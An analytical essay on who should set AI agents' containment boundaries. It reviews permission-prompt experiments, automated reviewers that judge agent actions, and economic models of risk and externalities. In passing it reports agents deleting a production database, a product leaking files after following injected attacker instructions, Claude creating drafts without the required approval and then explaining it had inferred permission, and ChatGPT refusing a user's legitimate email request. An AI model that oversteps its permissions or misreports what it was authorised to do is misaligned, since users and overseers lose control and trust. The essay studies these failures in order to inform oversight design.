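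The reviewer has improved since then. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it with artificial cases, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository is public. The share of attacks the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks Anthropic had seen and a separate set Anthropic had not seen.

The reviewer did far worse in an outside test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used tasks where the user's aim was clear but the target or the level of risk was not. It missed 81% of the unsafe actions, partly because agents often made the harmful change by editing a project file, which the reviewer does not check. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's figures to the different kind of task, and they tested an earlier version, in April. They also had no human comparison, so users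 might have done just as badly. Still, the 89% applies only to clearly dangerous commands, and a good deal of real damage starts with a vague request.

The post that reported the experiment also describes a prompt injection test by an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even with every check bypassed, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, so the result is mostly due to the models themselves, and the reviewer had almost nothing left to stop. Willison (2026), a developer who had predicted a coding-agent security disaster for that year, wrote that he would "like to see more independent confirmation".

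Anthropic calls the reviewer a substantial improvement for people who were skipping all checks, but "arguably a regression" for people who were carefully approving every action. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This supports making the reviewer the default, since a default should suit the typical user, who does not read closely, but not making it compulsory, because the careful minority would be worse off.

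### Cannot judge, or do not

How a vendor should respond when people approve bad commands depends on why they approve them. Fewer prompts would help if people are tired, but even close attention won't help if the prompt leaves out information they need to judge the command.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set up automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. (A few reports evidently fall into both groups.) One such prompt showed the routine-looking command `python3 setup.py` but not the contents of the script it would run. Because these are all reports of damage, they don't measure how often approvals go wrong, but they do show that some users who read the prompt could not have judged the risk from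 it.

Users are also busy. As *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out, the person approving an agent's actions is also trying to get a job done with it, checking its work and thinking ahead to the consequences. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster. In their survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These figures probably overstate how careful users are, because people tend to describe themselves favorably.

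Asking for approval more often can therefore make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues this using a model of a reviewer who tires, not human subjects. Anthropic's figures can be used for a rough check. If a product asks about everything, its users will tire and stop about 5% of dangerous commands. If it asks seldom enough to keep them fresh, they would stop about 17% of the dangerous commands they see. Even if the product's filter showed them only a third of the dangerous commands, they would stop a little under 6% of the total, which is slightly better but still poor. Attackers can make things worse. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to wear reviewers down or to show them a harmless-looking summary.

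People seem to do better when a prompt describes an action in plain language. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an independent experiment with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as answering email and booking a ride to the airport. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for. Every prompt described the action in everyday words, including any recipient, data or amount of money. Participants who had to approve each action blocked 59.6% of the actions that exceeded the user's request.

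That is more than four times the refusal rate among Anthropic's testers, but the experiments are too different to compare directly. Yan's participants saw an unwanted action in more than a third of their prompts and finished the study in about eleven minutes, while Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command in a session that could run past 50 prompts.

It is also unclear which approvals count as mistakes. Of the participants who reviewed each action individually, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do. Only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. The participants who allowed the call did not mind that the agent exceeded its instructions, and they had hardly misjudged a risk.

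Yan's experiment also had a group whose agent came with an automated reviewer, though this one could only allow an action or refer it to the participant. It referred all seven unwanted actions, and participants then approved 46% of them. If the reviewer had blocked everything it referred, it would have stopped all seven, but also 3 of the 11 actions that the task required. A vendor that takes the decision away from users would therefore have prevented more overreach here, but would also have hindered legitimate work.

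### Choosing a boundary once

None of this is quite about the containment boundary. Users who approve commands decide quickly, in the middle of other work, about something that may be hard to read. People who do this badly might still be good at setting a boundary, which means deciding once, in advance, which folders and addresses the agent may reach.

That was part of the reasoning behind Claude Code's sandbox. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) presented it as a way to set limits once, so that the agent can work within them without asking about each action. Anthropic reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. Users therefore have fewer decisions to make and can give each one more attention, whether the vendor or the user sets the boundary.

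The limits practitioners say they would place on agents are encouraging. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1% were more comfortable granting read-only access, and 81.3% were more likely to agree when the scope of access was clearly bounded. Majorities said they would never give an agent sensitive data (61.7%) or administrator rights over the machine (56.1%). A security engineer would approve of most of these limits, and a sandbox could enforce nearly all of them.

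Users' behavior is less encouraging. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which allow nearly as much. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all checks bypassed. Users made these standing decisions in advance, and many of the decisions leave no meaningful limit. Perhaps that is because people wrote the rules to avoid prompts rather than to set a boundary. Some of them also run agents in disposable containers.

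Yan's third group comes closest to a controlled test. Before the simulated day began, 35 participants set one rule each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Each rule could allow such actions, forbid them, or have the agent ask every time. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who approved every action individually.

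This happened mostly because they had not drawn a boundary. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they were prompted for most decisions, and they then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they saw. In 56 cases, participants were prompted about an action they had said before the task that the agent should never take, and they approved it in 24 of them. Participants in all three groups still reported a high degree of control.

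In the simulated day, every attempt to read private information went beyond the task, so a flat ban would not have blocked any required actions. Participants could not know that in advance, so it was reasonable that 23 of the 35 chose "ask". Forbidding a broad category can block necessary work. The participants who did forbid something blocked 11 required actions in total.

Yan cannot say why people who set rules approved more when asked. Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group later than the rest, but the difference was just as large among those recruited at the start. The participants also had no real money or data at risk. The experiment doesn't show that users draw bad boundaries, since so few drew any. It does show that people choose "ask me" when it is offered, which leaves the product relying on prompts again. Cowork avoids this for files by making the user pick a folder, with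 no option to decide later, file by file.

### Matching isolation to the user

Cowork's design follows Anthropic's general principle that the less able users are to oversee an agent, the stronger its isolation should be. Anthropic's engineers consider it a failure either to burden experts with friction or to trust novices with decisions they do not understand.

Setting the boundary by each user's capacity to judge risk is sensible, and it improves on the simple argument for vendor control because the answer can vary with the person. But capacity is hard to measure. Claude Code launched with permission prompts because its typical user could evaluate a command, yet approval fatigue appeared within weeks. Those users had the expertise but stopped applying it. A product that sorts people by occupation therefore misses whether they are using their expertise, which can change during the day, since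 a developer may judge a command well at nine in the morning and approve the same one without thinking at five.

Asking users to rate their own understanding is unlikely to help. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73.0% said they fully understood what their agents were doing. In the interviews, where people had to explain what they understood, almost half described a partial understanding or none.

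According to The Decoder's report on an Anthropic study, new users of Claude Code let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users do so about twice as often, but they also interrupt the agent more. Anthropic's engineers see this as a shift from checking each step to intervening when the agent goes off course. The Decoder notes that the rise in interruptions is modest.

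This way of working can be good oversight of a long task that drifts slowly, but it does not protect against a single fast, irreversible action. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, too fast for anyone to interrupt. Anthropic's engineers add that drift gets harder to notice as agents write longer commands and work in groups. If experienced users look at fewer individual steps than novices do, they depend more on a limit that holds when they are not looking. Read strictly, the principle would give experts wide latitude over work they can inspect and undo, and a firm boundary around deletions, credentials and anything else they would notice too late.

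### What only the user can say

The testers can be compared with the reviewer because a clearly dangerous command is dangerous whoever approves it. But many permissions have no answer that is right for everyone. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that manages someone's email and is asked to forward the details of a family reunion. The user knows at once whether the sender is a cousin or a stranger. The agent may have no way to find out, and the vendor certainly has none.

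Janus is a test bed for different ways of involving the user. Brigham and colleagues built six permission assistants, which divide decisions differently between the user and the software, and tested them in three scenarios. They found that user input could make the agent significantly more secure and protect privacy better, and that AI help with the decisions could reduce the user's mental effort. No design did best everywhere. One assistant turns a single decision into a broader rule, but Yan notes that in the Janus tests a rule that suited one case might not fit a later one.

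However, three simulated users answered the prompts in these tests, so the results show how useful an answer is when given with a certain degree of care, but not how much care real users take. Brigham and colleagues are aware of this and conclude that designers have to allow for permission fatigue. Their finding that user input is critical is compatible with Anthropic's finding that users approve nearly anything, because the information is valuable even though a stream of prompts is a poor way to collect it.

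Survey evidence also suggests that users have preferences that a system could collect. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) asked participants which data a future assistant could share with which app. According to a summary in *PrivacySIM* (2026), the 203 American adults who took part disagreed widely, and few requests got the same answer from everyone. The same person might share a location with one app and refuse it to another. Participants were first asked about their views on privacy to get them thinking about the subject, so people may be less particular on an ordinary day.

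Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that the security of agents depends fundamentally on how people and agents interact, not only on better algorithms. They examined 21 agent products and found that most already rely on users to set rules, give approvals or choose a scope. On this view, if users answer badly, vendors should ask better questions rather than take the decision away from them.

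Today's products seldom try to help users judge the risk they accept. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI and found that they tend towards two extremes. Either the user answers constant prompts, or a model decides and the user has little view of how it does so and little control over it. Anthropic's experiment compared these two arrangements and found that the model was much better than users at catching obvious dangers. It did not include a product that asks a few plain-language questions about things only the user knows, then enforces the answers with a sandbox.

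## Can the vendor choose well for every user?

Evidence that users misjudge risk supports vendor control only if the vendor would judge it better. People who would leave the choice to users or deployers give three reasons to doubt that the vendor would. A vendor doesn't know what each user's work requires. Users remove limits that get in their way, so a strict rule may protect fewer people than it seems to. Finally, vendors have commercial interests, and their boundaries sometimes fail.

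### One passport rule, two travellers

Michael and Roesner distinguish product-level permissions, which apply one rule to everyone who uses an agent, from user-level permissions, which can differ from person to person. Their example of a product-level rule stops an agent from sending passport details to any website except a recognised airline's. This rule obstructs a traveller who books through a specialist agency and wants the agency to have the details. It is also too loose for someone who never wants an agent to share their passport details. If the vendor adds the agency to the list, the change helps the traveller but also allows the agent to send the other user's details to one more website.

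A vendor can find out which websites belong to airlines, but it can't know which of the two travellers it is serving unless somebody tells it. Similarly, in the bug fix example, whether the agent should be able to read the folder next to the project depends on whether that folder holds hobby files or a client's payroll, and the vendor's engineers have never seen its contents.

The general argument predates AI agents. In a talk at Google, *The Coming Civil War over General Purpose Computing*, Doctorow (2012) points out that programmers cannot anticipate every situation their code will meet, while users can see the situation they are in. He takes the idea from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who thought that expertise is scattered and that the people closest to a decision usually know most about it. His main example is office workers who brought PCs and spreadsheets to work against their IT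 departments' wishes, sometimes risking their jobs, because the company mainframe could not do what they needed. Their employers ended up making a great deal of money from the machines.

Doctorow chose a case that turned out well. He mentions the harms IT departments were trying to prevent, such as infected USB sticks and holes in the company's network defences, but he does not weigh them against the gains.

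### How often users have to be right

A hypothetical example shows how much the differences between users matter. Suppose a coding agent offers loose or strict limits. Half its users work in disposable containers and gain 90 units of value from loose limits, after subtracting expected losses. The other half keep customer data on the same machine as the agent and gain only 10. Everyone gains 40 from strict limits.

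| | Loose limits | Strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| Users in disposable containers | 90 | 40 |
| Users with customer data nearby | 10 | 40 |
| Average | 50 | 40 |

If the vendor must set one rule for everyone, it should choose loose limits, for an average of 50. If every user chooses correctly, the first half get 90 and the second half get 40, for an average of 65.

Now suppose that a share *q* of each group chooses wrongly. The first group averages 90 − 50*q* and the second 40 − 30*q*, so the overall average is 65 − 40*q*. This is better than the vendor's single rule, which averages 50, as long as *q* is below 37.5%, so users do not have to be especially good judges to benefit from free choice. If they choose by tossing a coin, they average 45, and the vendor's rule is better.

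The threshold depends on how much harm a mistake does. If the second group loses 100 under loose limits instead of gaining 10, strict limits become the best single rule. Free choice then averages 65 − 95*q* and beats the strict rule's 40 only while *q* is below about 26%. A smaller loss can raise the threshold instead. If the second group loses 10, both single rules average only 40, and the threshold rises to 50%. All these numbers count only the user's own gains and losses, so they would overstate the value of a boundary that exposes other people to harm.

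The kind of mistake users make also matters. With the original numbers, if the only mistake is that some users with customer data choose loose limits, free choice never does worse than the best single rule. This holds even if all users with customer data make the mistake, because the single rule would have given them loose limits anyway.

None of the experiments on permission prompts measures *q*, the share of people who pick the wrong setting in advance. Anthropic's 1,053 testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, but they were judging single commands during a task.

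The vendor could also sort its customers itself, although the example assumes that it must treat everyone alike. If it puts a share *r* of each group in the wrong category, the average is 65 − 40*r*, which is better than under free choice whenever *r* is smaller than *q*. Anthropic already sorts crudely, by giving its office agent a virtual machine and by starting organisations that use its health-privacy configuration in Manual mode. An agent could probably also detect whether it is running in a container, which is most of what the vendor needs to know in this example, but it would have more trouble telling customer data from test data that looks the same.

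Removing an option that is worse than strict limits for both groups can only help, so a vendor can also do this without knowing anything about the individual. But few real options are that bad. Even Codex's `--yolo` flag has a legitimate use inside a container.

### Turning what users know into a rule

Users may know what they want but be unable to express it in a form that an agent's software can enforce. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 systems proposed between 2024 and 2026 that let permissions differ between users. For each system, they recorded how the user states a rule, how the system turns that rule into an internal policy, and how it enforces the policy.

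Every way of stating a rule has a drawback. Some systems offer a short menu, such as "always", "once" and "never", which is easy to use but can't express "only my travel agency". Others accept structured rules or program code, which can express nearly anything but take time to learn. Six accept ordinary language, which suits most people, but software then has to translate the sentence into a policy, and a model doing this can get the meaning wrong. Another five ask the user for no rules and predict the policy from the task and its context. These systems treat users differently, but they do so by guessing what each user wants.

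Michael and Roesner looked for three qualities:

- **Little effort for the user:** 12 of the 21 systems aimed for this.
- **Rules with a precise formal meaning:** 11 systems had these.
- **Enforcement without a model's judgement:** in 12 systems, ordinary code or the user decides whether an action breaks a rule.

No system had all three. FIDES, a design that limits where an agent can send information, fixes its security policy for everyone. PRUDENTIA, a later system that builds on FIDES, gives users some influence by prompting them on every query to override the default policy, but these interruptions wear users down.

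Only six of the systems clearly let people change or withdraw a permission after granting it. This is a serious gap, because people's first choice of boundary is often a guess. Michael and Roesner think a system with all three qualities is technically achievable, so the difficulty may not last. The right boundary depends on things that users know and that vendors currently have no good way to find out.

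Information can also go from the vendor to the user. The law professor Jonathan Zittrain proposed something like this for personal computers in the book chapter *Stopping the Future of the Internet* (2008). Volunteers' machines would report how new programs behaved. Before running an unfamiliar program, users would see how many other people ran it, whether experts vouched for it and how often it seemed to cause crashes. They would then decide according to their own risk preferences.

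An agent vendor could do the same for network addresses, by showing how many other customers allow an address and whether it has caused trouble. Users could then combine what the vendor learns from many customers with what they know about their own work. But popularity is a poor measure of safety. Anthropic's own address would have scored very well, yet Cowork leaked files through it when following an attacker's instructions.

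### Limits that slow people down

A boundary protects only the people who leave it on, and many Claude Code users bypass some of its approval prompts. According to Anthropic's figures for June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and apparently almost all of these users had written one broad enough to remove most of the protection. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

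A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The 62% figure is harder to interpret because it groups users who removed every check with users who may have sensibly turned off the prompt for one harmless command.

Strict limits can protect less than milder ones if more users turn them off. Suppose strict limits stop 90% of harmful actions when left on, but 30% of users turn them off. Overall, they stop 63%. If milder limits stop 70% and only 5% of users turn them off, they stop 66.5% overall. These totals assume that every user runs the same risk. If the people who turn off the strict limits mostly work in disposable containers, where an agent can do little damage, the strict limits are still the better choice. If those people are in a hurry on production systems, the strict limits do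 even worse.

Anthropic's figures don't separate these groups. They also concern prompts, which interrupt people, and a containment boundary can be much less intrusive, as the fall in prompts under Claude Code's sandbox showed. Engineers at Microsoft came to a similar view after running Azure SRE Agent, which works on live cloud systems, for a year. They found that if every meaningful action needs approval, a person is still operating the system one click at a time. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Mehta and Agarwal, 2026) explains that they assume the agent will eventually do the wrong thing and put the controls in its environment, beyond its reach. They keep human review for irreversible actions with serious consequences.

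This answers much of the evasion argument, because people who rarely run into a boundary have little reason to remove it. But a sandbox still gets in the way sometimes. The bug fix, for example, needs network access to install a dependency, and a developer who is blocked by this ten times a day may well turn on full access and leave it on.

The vendor could also remove bypass mode, but if its limits annoy laptop users, some will switch to a vendor with looser limits. An employer has more power because it can forbid bypass mode and decide which programs run on its machines, although Doctorow's office workers got around their employers' restrictions too.

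The vendor could also make the default less obstructive. One of Anthropic's customers, the payroll software company Gusto, adopted auto mode because prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing every check. About 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May have included a denial, which suggests that the reviewer has some effect. The 25% figure for bypass mode dates from June, before the default changed in August, so it can't show whether the new default gets people to stop using bypass mode.

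The evasion argument is therefore a good reason for vendors to choose limits that people will tolerate, but a much weaker reason to let users choose them, since many of the users in these figures had set almost no limits.

### What the vendor gains from autonomy

A vendor also considers its own interests when choosing. Anthropic promoted auto mode partly on productivity, and wrote that it makes it more practical to leave models such as Claude Opus 5 running for hours on large tasks. Longer runs generally use more computing, which Anthropic sells. If the agent deletes a customer's database during such a run, the customer bears most of the direct loss.

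A vendor's interest can also favour tighter limits, because vendors compete on security. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with automatic review, and reported that 5.83% of the prompt injection attacks succeeded, against none for Claude models in auto mode. The testers had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the numbers may no longer hold. But a company that advertises such figures has a reason to keep them low. Anthropic also stopped charging subscribers for the extra computing that the reviewer uses in Claude Code, which removed a reason to switch it off.

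Competition works best on qualities that customers can compare. Prompts annoy people at once, and a well-publicised attack damages a brand. A customer is much less likely to notice that a default lets the agent read more folders than it needs. If commercial motives distort vendors' choices, they probably distort settings like that one most.

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, worry instead that vendors will design agents to serve the vendors' own interests. They expect the first successful agents to be "platform agents" of this kind, controlled by the big technology companies or by firms that hope to join them. Such an agent could favour the company's products, collect detailed knowledge of the user and make it hard to switch to a competitor. They also warn that the guardrails that stop an agent from misbehaving would give these companies fine-grained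 control over what people can do with it.

A vendor could use a containment boundary to favor some businesses over others, because a list of websites an agent may contact is also a list of businesses it may deal with. The owner of an app store has similar power over software developers. A rule with a sound security purpose can still increase the vendor's influence. For example, OpenAI's index for Codex's web searches exposes the agent to fewer malicious pages, but it also lets OpenAI influence what the agent reads. A user might want to be able to change that setting even without suspecting OpenAI of abusing its influence.

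Kapoor and colleagues based their forecast on how search, shopping and social media companies have behaved, and their argument applies better to an agent that buys things than to one that fixes code. They propose "agent advocates", which would answer only to the user and could run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. That would remove the conflict of interest but not prompt injection, so someone would still have to set the advocate's boundary. Its user would face the same difficult choices with less help from a vendor.

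Researchers have done little work on protecting users from the vendor. Of the 21 systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed, only one treats the agent's provider as a possible adversary.

### Approvals the user never saw

Leaving the boundary to the vendor is easier to accept if the product's settings work as described. In late May and early June 2026, Michael and Roesner tested this on the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT's chat and agent modes. They created new accounts, granted each product a few permissions where it offered any, gave it tasks under every available setting, and then checked whether withdrawing the permissions worked.

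The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each action: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". When creating an email draft was set to "Needs approval", Claude sometimes created one without asking. The browser's log showed that the software had marked the request as needing no approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their prompt. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, and the log is stronger. The researchers reproduced the result at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

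An unsent draft does little harm, and someone who asks for a draft has arguably approved it. But the setting did not work as it appeared to, which matters more. A user who wanted Claude to ask every time could get that only by cutting off access to the tool.

The other products had different problems. Cowork offered no way to withdraw access to a folder from a session that already had it. New sessions started without the permission, but reopening the old session restored it. ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval for every action its permissions covered, and users couldn't approve any in advance. Its agent mode, which works through a remote browser, had no permission settings and used Gmail freely. ChatGPT also refused to send an email that looked like a prompt injection, although the user had written it and asked ChatGPT to send it.

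Of the five, Codex was the most open about its automated reviewer. The reviewer's setting was visible and off by default, but it applied to every tool in a session at once.

The researchers observed five products from the outside over a few weeks, and vendors change such products often. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps, and the announcement described the reviewer. A vendor can fix a hidden approval by disclosing it, without giving users any more authority. But until the researchers read the log, the only evidence users had about the boundary was the vendor's own menu.

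### When the vendor's boundary fails

Vendors also make mistakes in the boundary itself. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, people outside Anthropic reported several vulnerabilities in Claude Code. In three of them, the program acted on material from a project before the user had agreed to trust that project, so even a user who would have refused was not protected. Anthropic changed the program to wait for the user's answer first.

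The leak of files through Anthropic's own address was another failure of the boundary. Anthropic's engineers concluded from these incidents that the weakest parts of a boundary are usually the ones a company builds for itself. The standard components, such as the software that runs virtual machines, had already withstood years of attacks and held up, but the parts Anthropic had written around them failed.

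All of this comes from Anthropic, which chose to publish it. A vendor that publishes nothing may have had just as many failures.

These failures don't clearly favour leaving the choice to the user. A user who picks the strictest setting a vendor offers still relies on the vendor's code to enforce it. Users who build their own boundary are writing the same kind of custom component that failed at Anthropic, usually with less expertise and with nobody testing it. A vendor can also fix a flaw for all its customers at once. Anthropic has published the code of Claude Code's sandbox so that outsiders can inspect it.

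The disadvantage is that a single flaw exposes all those customers at once. The best protection is a second boundary from a different source, such as a standard container around the agent or a credential that works only in a test environment. The vendor cannot supply a boundary that is independent of itself, so the deployer, the user or a service owner has to provide this one.

### Owning the machine

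Some people think that the owner of a computer should control it even if the vendor would choose better. Zittrain (2008), in *The Future of the Internet*, contrasted the Apple II, an early home computer for which anyone could write programs, with the first iPhone, on which Apple decided what would run. He called open machines like the Apple II "generative" because outsiders could use them to make things that the manufacturer had never imagined. He feared that viruses and spam would drive ordinary users to demand locked devices, and that these devices would make government surveillance easier.

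Doctorow sides with owners for three reasons. The first is property rights, because he thinks a person who buys a thing should be able to do what they like with it, even if that costs the seller money. The second is human rights, because people increasingly depend on computers to move, hear and speak to each other, and whoever can override those computers has power over them. The third is security, because if a computer can run programs its owner can't see or stop, any attacker who takes over that feature can use it to hide.

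Doctorow does not oppose all controls. Many computers contain a chip that can check which software is about to run. Under what he calls "lockdown", the chip accepts only software from parties that someone other than the owner has chosen. Under what he calls "certainty", the owner decides whom to trust and the chip reports accurately what it finds. A containment boundary could follow the "certainty" model, with the vendor enforcing limits that the user picks and reporting accurately on what the agent did. By that standard, a "Needs approval" setting fails if the agent sometimes acts without asking, even though the user can change the setting.

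The ownership principle gives a laptop's owner a claim over the laptop, but not over other people's servers and accounts that an agent on it can reach. In the freelancer's case, the principle supports her claim over her computer and her client's claim over the server.

It also doesn't settle disputes between an owner and a user. On a company laptop, strict property rights would give the employer full control, including the power to read an employee's private messages. Doctorow finds this unacceptable and argues that people should have some rights over computers they use but don't own. He says he has no solution.

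*Stopping the Future of the Internet* describes a compromise that resembles how many developers now run agents. A PC would behave like two separate machines. A "Green" one would hold reliable software and important documents, and a "Red" one would be for experiments, with a button to restore it to a safe state. Zittrain raised the main objections himself:

- If users could correctly decide what belongs on each machine, they could probably decide what to run on an ordinary PC.
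- An infected Red machine could still attack other people's computers.
- Much of a PC's usefulness comes from programs being able to reach everything on it.

The first objection seems too strong, because deciding once that an agent belongs on the Red machine is easier than judging each thing it does there. The third objection is more troublesome for agents. An agent that fixes bugs needs the project's real code and, at the end, a credential that works outside the Red machine.

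Zittrain, a leading defender of open computers, has become more cautious since then, and did not think that the owner's freedom settled the matter for agents. Interviewed in *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024), he recalled that his book had celebrated a world in which nobody needed accreditation from a government or a platform to put something new online. But he said that internet-connected machines should not act in the world unattended, or give up their private contents, without getting the user's confirmation. He conceded that this was no solution, because people click through such requests. He also worried that when agents act between different firms and markets, "nobody is asked to internalize the risk".

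### Treating the model as an insider

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, makes the most prominent recent case for letting the deployer set the boundary in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026), an essay he posted on X on 10 October. He argues that engineers could trace what a traditional program did to particular lines of code, but cannot trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or internal settings. Yet companies give models sensitive data and let them take important actions. He concludes that a company remains responsible for what a model does on its behalf, whatever the provider has promised.

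Nadella proposes treating every advanced model as a company treats a powerful employee, who may be loyal and still make a mistake or fall victim to an attacker. Companies manage this risk by giving each employee an identity, limiting their access and recording what they do. Nadella wants the same for models, with controls outside the model that it cannot alter. He also wants these controls outside what he calls "nested black boxes", in which one opaque model watches another.

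Two of his seven principles concern the containment boundary. Under these principles, organisations should decide independently what a model can access and do. They should also assume from the start that the model is compromised and contain it, and an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task. He sums up the aim as separating "the supply of intelligence from the authority over it".

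The argument about commercial motives also applies to Nadella. When he made a related case for customer control in July, Fortune (2026) remarked that his position was good for his own business. Microsoft's *Achieving success with AI* (2026), from June, advises companies not to depend on any one model or harness, and presents the company's product Agent 365 as the "control plane" for observing, governing and managing agents. A customer who follows Nadella's advice by buying Agent 365 takes authority from one vendor but gives much of it to Microsoft.

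His motive does not make him wrong. His main premise, that nobody can yet trace a model's behaviour the way engineers trace a program's, applies to Microsoft's models as much as anyone's. His conclusion that the deployer should have control also holds up reasonably well. A company can contain a model without understanding it if it knows which of its own systems matter, and it knows that better than its suppliers do.

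However, the comparison with insiders does not support letting individual users set the boundary. Companies do not usually let employees decide their own access to the payroll system, and a company that followed Nadella would not let them decide their agents' access either. A developer who wanted looser limits would have to ask the security department, which might know as little about the bug fix as the vendor does.

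Nadella also has in mind a company with a security department. At PocketOS, the deletion took nine seconds, so an emergency brake would have helped only if someone had been ready to use it. The freelancer has no administrator, no central log and nobody else with the authority to stop her agent. Unless she builds something herself, her only independent controls are those the vendor ships and the limits her client has put on the credential.

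## When an agent acts on systems other people depend on

The freelancer configured the agent, but it runs on her client's server, so the client bears a risk it did not choose. Other people can bear the same risk without even having a contract with her. If the agent deleted the client's customer records, for example, it would also harm the customers, most of whom would never have heard of her.

Risk tolerance is a sensible guide to a user's own losses, because the person who takes the risk also gets the benefit. A developer can reasonably choose to risk her own files rather than answer prompts all day. But a customer whose order disappears never agreed to that risk and gets nothing from it. OpenAI's advice to configure Codex's sandbox according to one's risk tolerance therefore covers the risk to the user but not the risk to other people, which is an externality.

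### Three settings for one agent

Suppose a user can choose among three settings. The numbers are invented, and the losses are averages weighted by how likely each kind of damage is.

| Setting | User's benefit | User's own loss | Others' loss | Net for the user | Net for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxed | 60 | 5 | 1 | 55 | 54 |
| Approved sites only | 90 | 15 | 10 | 75 | 65 |
| Full access | 120 | 35 | 60 | 85 | 25 |

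The user picks full access, which leaves her with 85. For everyone combined, approved sites only is the best setting and full access is the worst. When she moves from approved sites to full access, she gains 10 and other people lose another 50. She can make this choice even when she is careful, alert and right in all her estimates, so better prompts and clearer warnings would not change it.

The people who bear the outside losses would also choose badly. They get none of the benefit, so they would want the agent sandboxed. Compared with allowing approved sites, sandboxing reduces their losses by 9 but leaves the user 20 worse off.

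One remedy is to make the user pay for some of the damage. If she pays a share *s* of others' losses, full access is worth 85 − 60*s* to her and approved sites are worth 75 − 10*s*. She keeps full access when *s* is below 20% and switches to approved sites when it is above 20%. She never chooses the sandbox, even if she pays for all the losses. The threshold is her extra gain from the looser setting divided by others' extra loss, here 10 divided by 50, so it rises with the value of the looser setting to her. If full access were worth another 20 to her, the threshold would be 60%.

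The user bears the victim's loss only if the victim notices the damage, traces it to the user and recovers the money. If victims notice half the time, trace the damage to the user in half of those cases and then recover 60% of what they lost, the user bears only 15% of the loss on average, which is below the 20% threshold. The user may also be unable to pay. Suppose the expected loss of 60 comes from a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying data worth 60,000. A freelancer with savings of 10,000 can lose no more than that, so she bears at most a sixth of the loss, however good the courts are.

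When liability doesn't lead the user to give up full access, an agreement with the people her agent could harm sometimes can. Others would save 50 if she gave it up, and she would accept anything over 10 to do so, so a payment between 10 and 50 would leave both sides better off. The freelancer and her client could agree on this in one clause of their contract, but thousands of strangers can't negotiate over an agent they don't know exists.

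The vendor doesn't bear the outside losses either, so none of this shows that the vendor should choose. If it removed full access, the total would rise from 25 to 65, but the product would be worth 10 less to each user and some would buy from a competitor. The externality is a reason for somebody to limit the user's choice, but the vendor is a good candidate only if something makes it take losses to outsiders into account.

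### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed a test for cases like this in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take a precaution only if it costs less than the accidents it would prevent. In a later article, he and Jon Hirschoff recast the test as who is best placed to compare those two costs and act on the result.

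Whether the vendor or the user should set an agent's containment boundary depends on the kind of failure. Suppose a flaw in a popular agent costs outsiders 500,000 a year. The vendor can fix it once for 100,000, while its 2,000 corporate customers could each work around it for 200, or 400,000 in total. The vendor is the cheapest avoider, the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. This should usually hold for faults that every copy of the product shares, such as a default that opens the network to everyone or a model that searches for passwords when it gets stuck.

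Now suppose the 500,000 comes from companies that leave powerful credentials where an agent can find them. To prevent this, the vendor would have to learn how each customer's systems fit together, which might cost 1,000 per customer, or two million in total. Each company already knows which of its tokens reach live data and can replace them for perhaps 100. The deployer is now by far the cheapest avoider, and making the vendor pay would either raise prices for careful companies or lead the vendor to restrict every customer.

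The user is best placed to prevent harm when the danger lies in a particular task. Only the person who writes "clean up the old branches" knows whether colleagues still need them, and she can say so in a few more words. A freelancer can email her client to say that she is using an agent. These precautions take little effort, but they depend on users remembering them at the right moment, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

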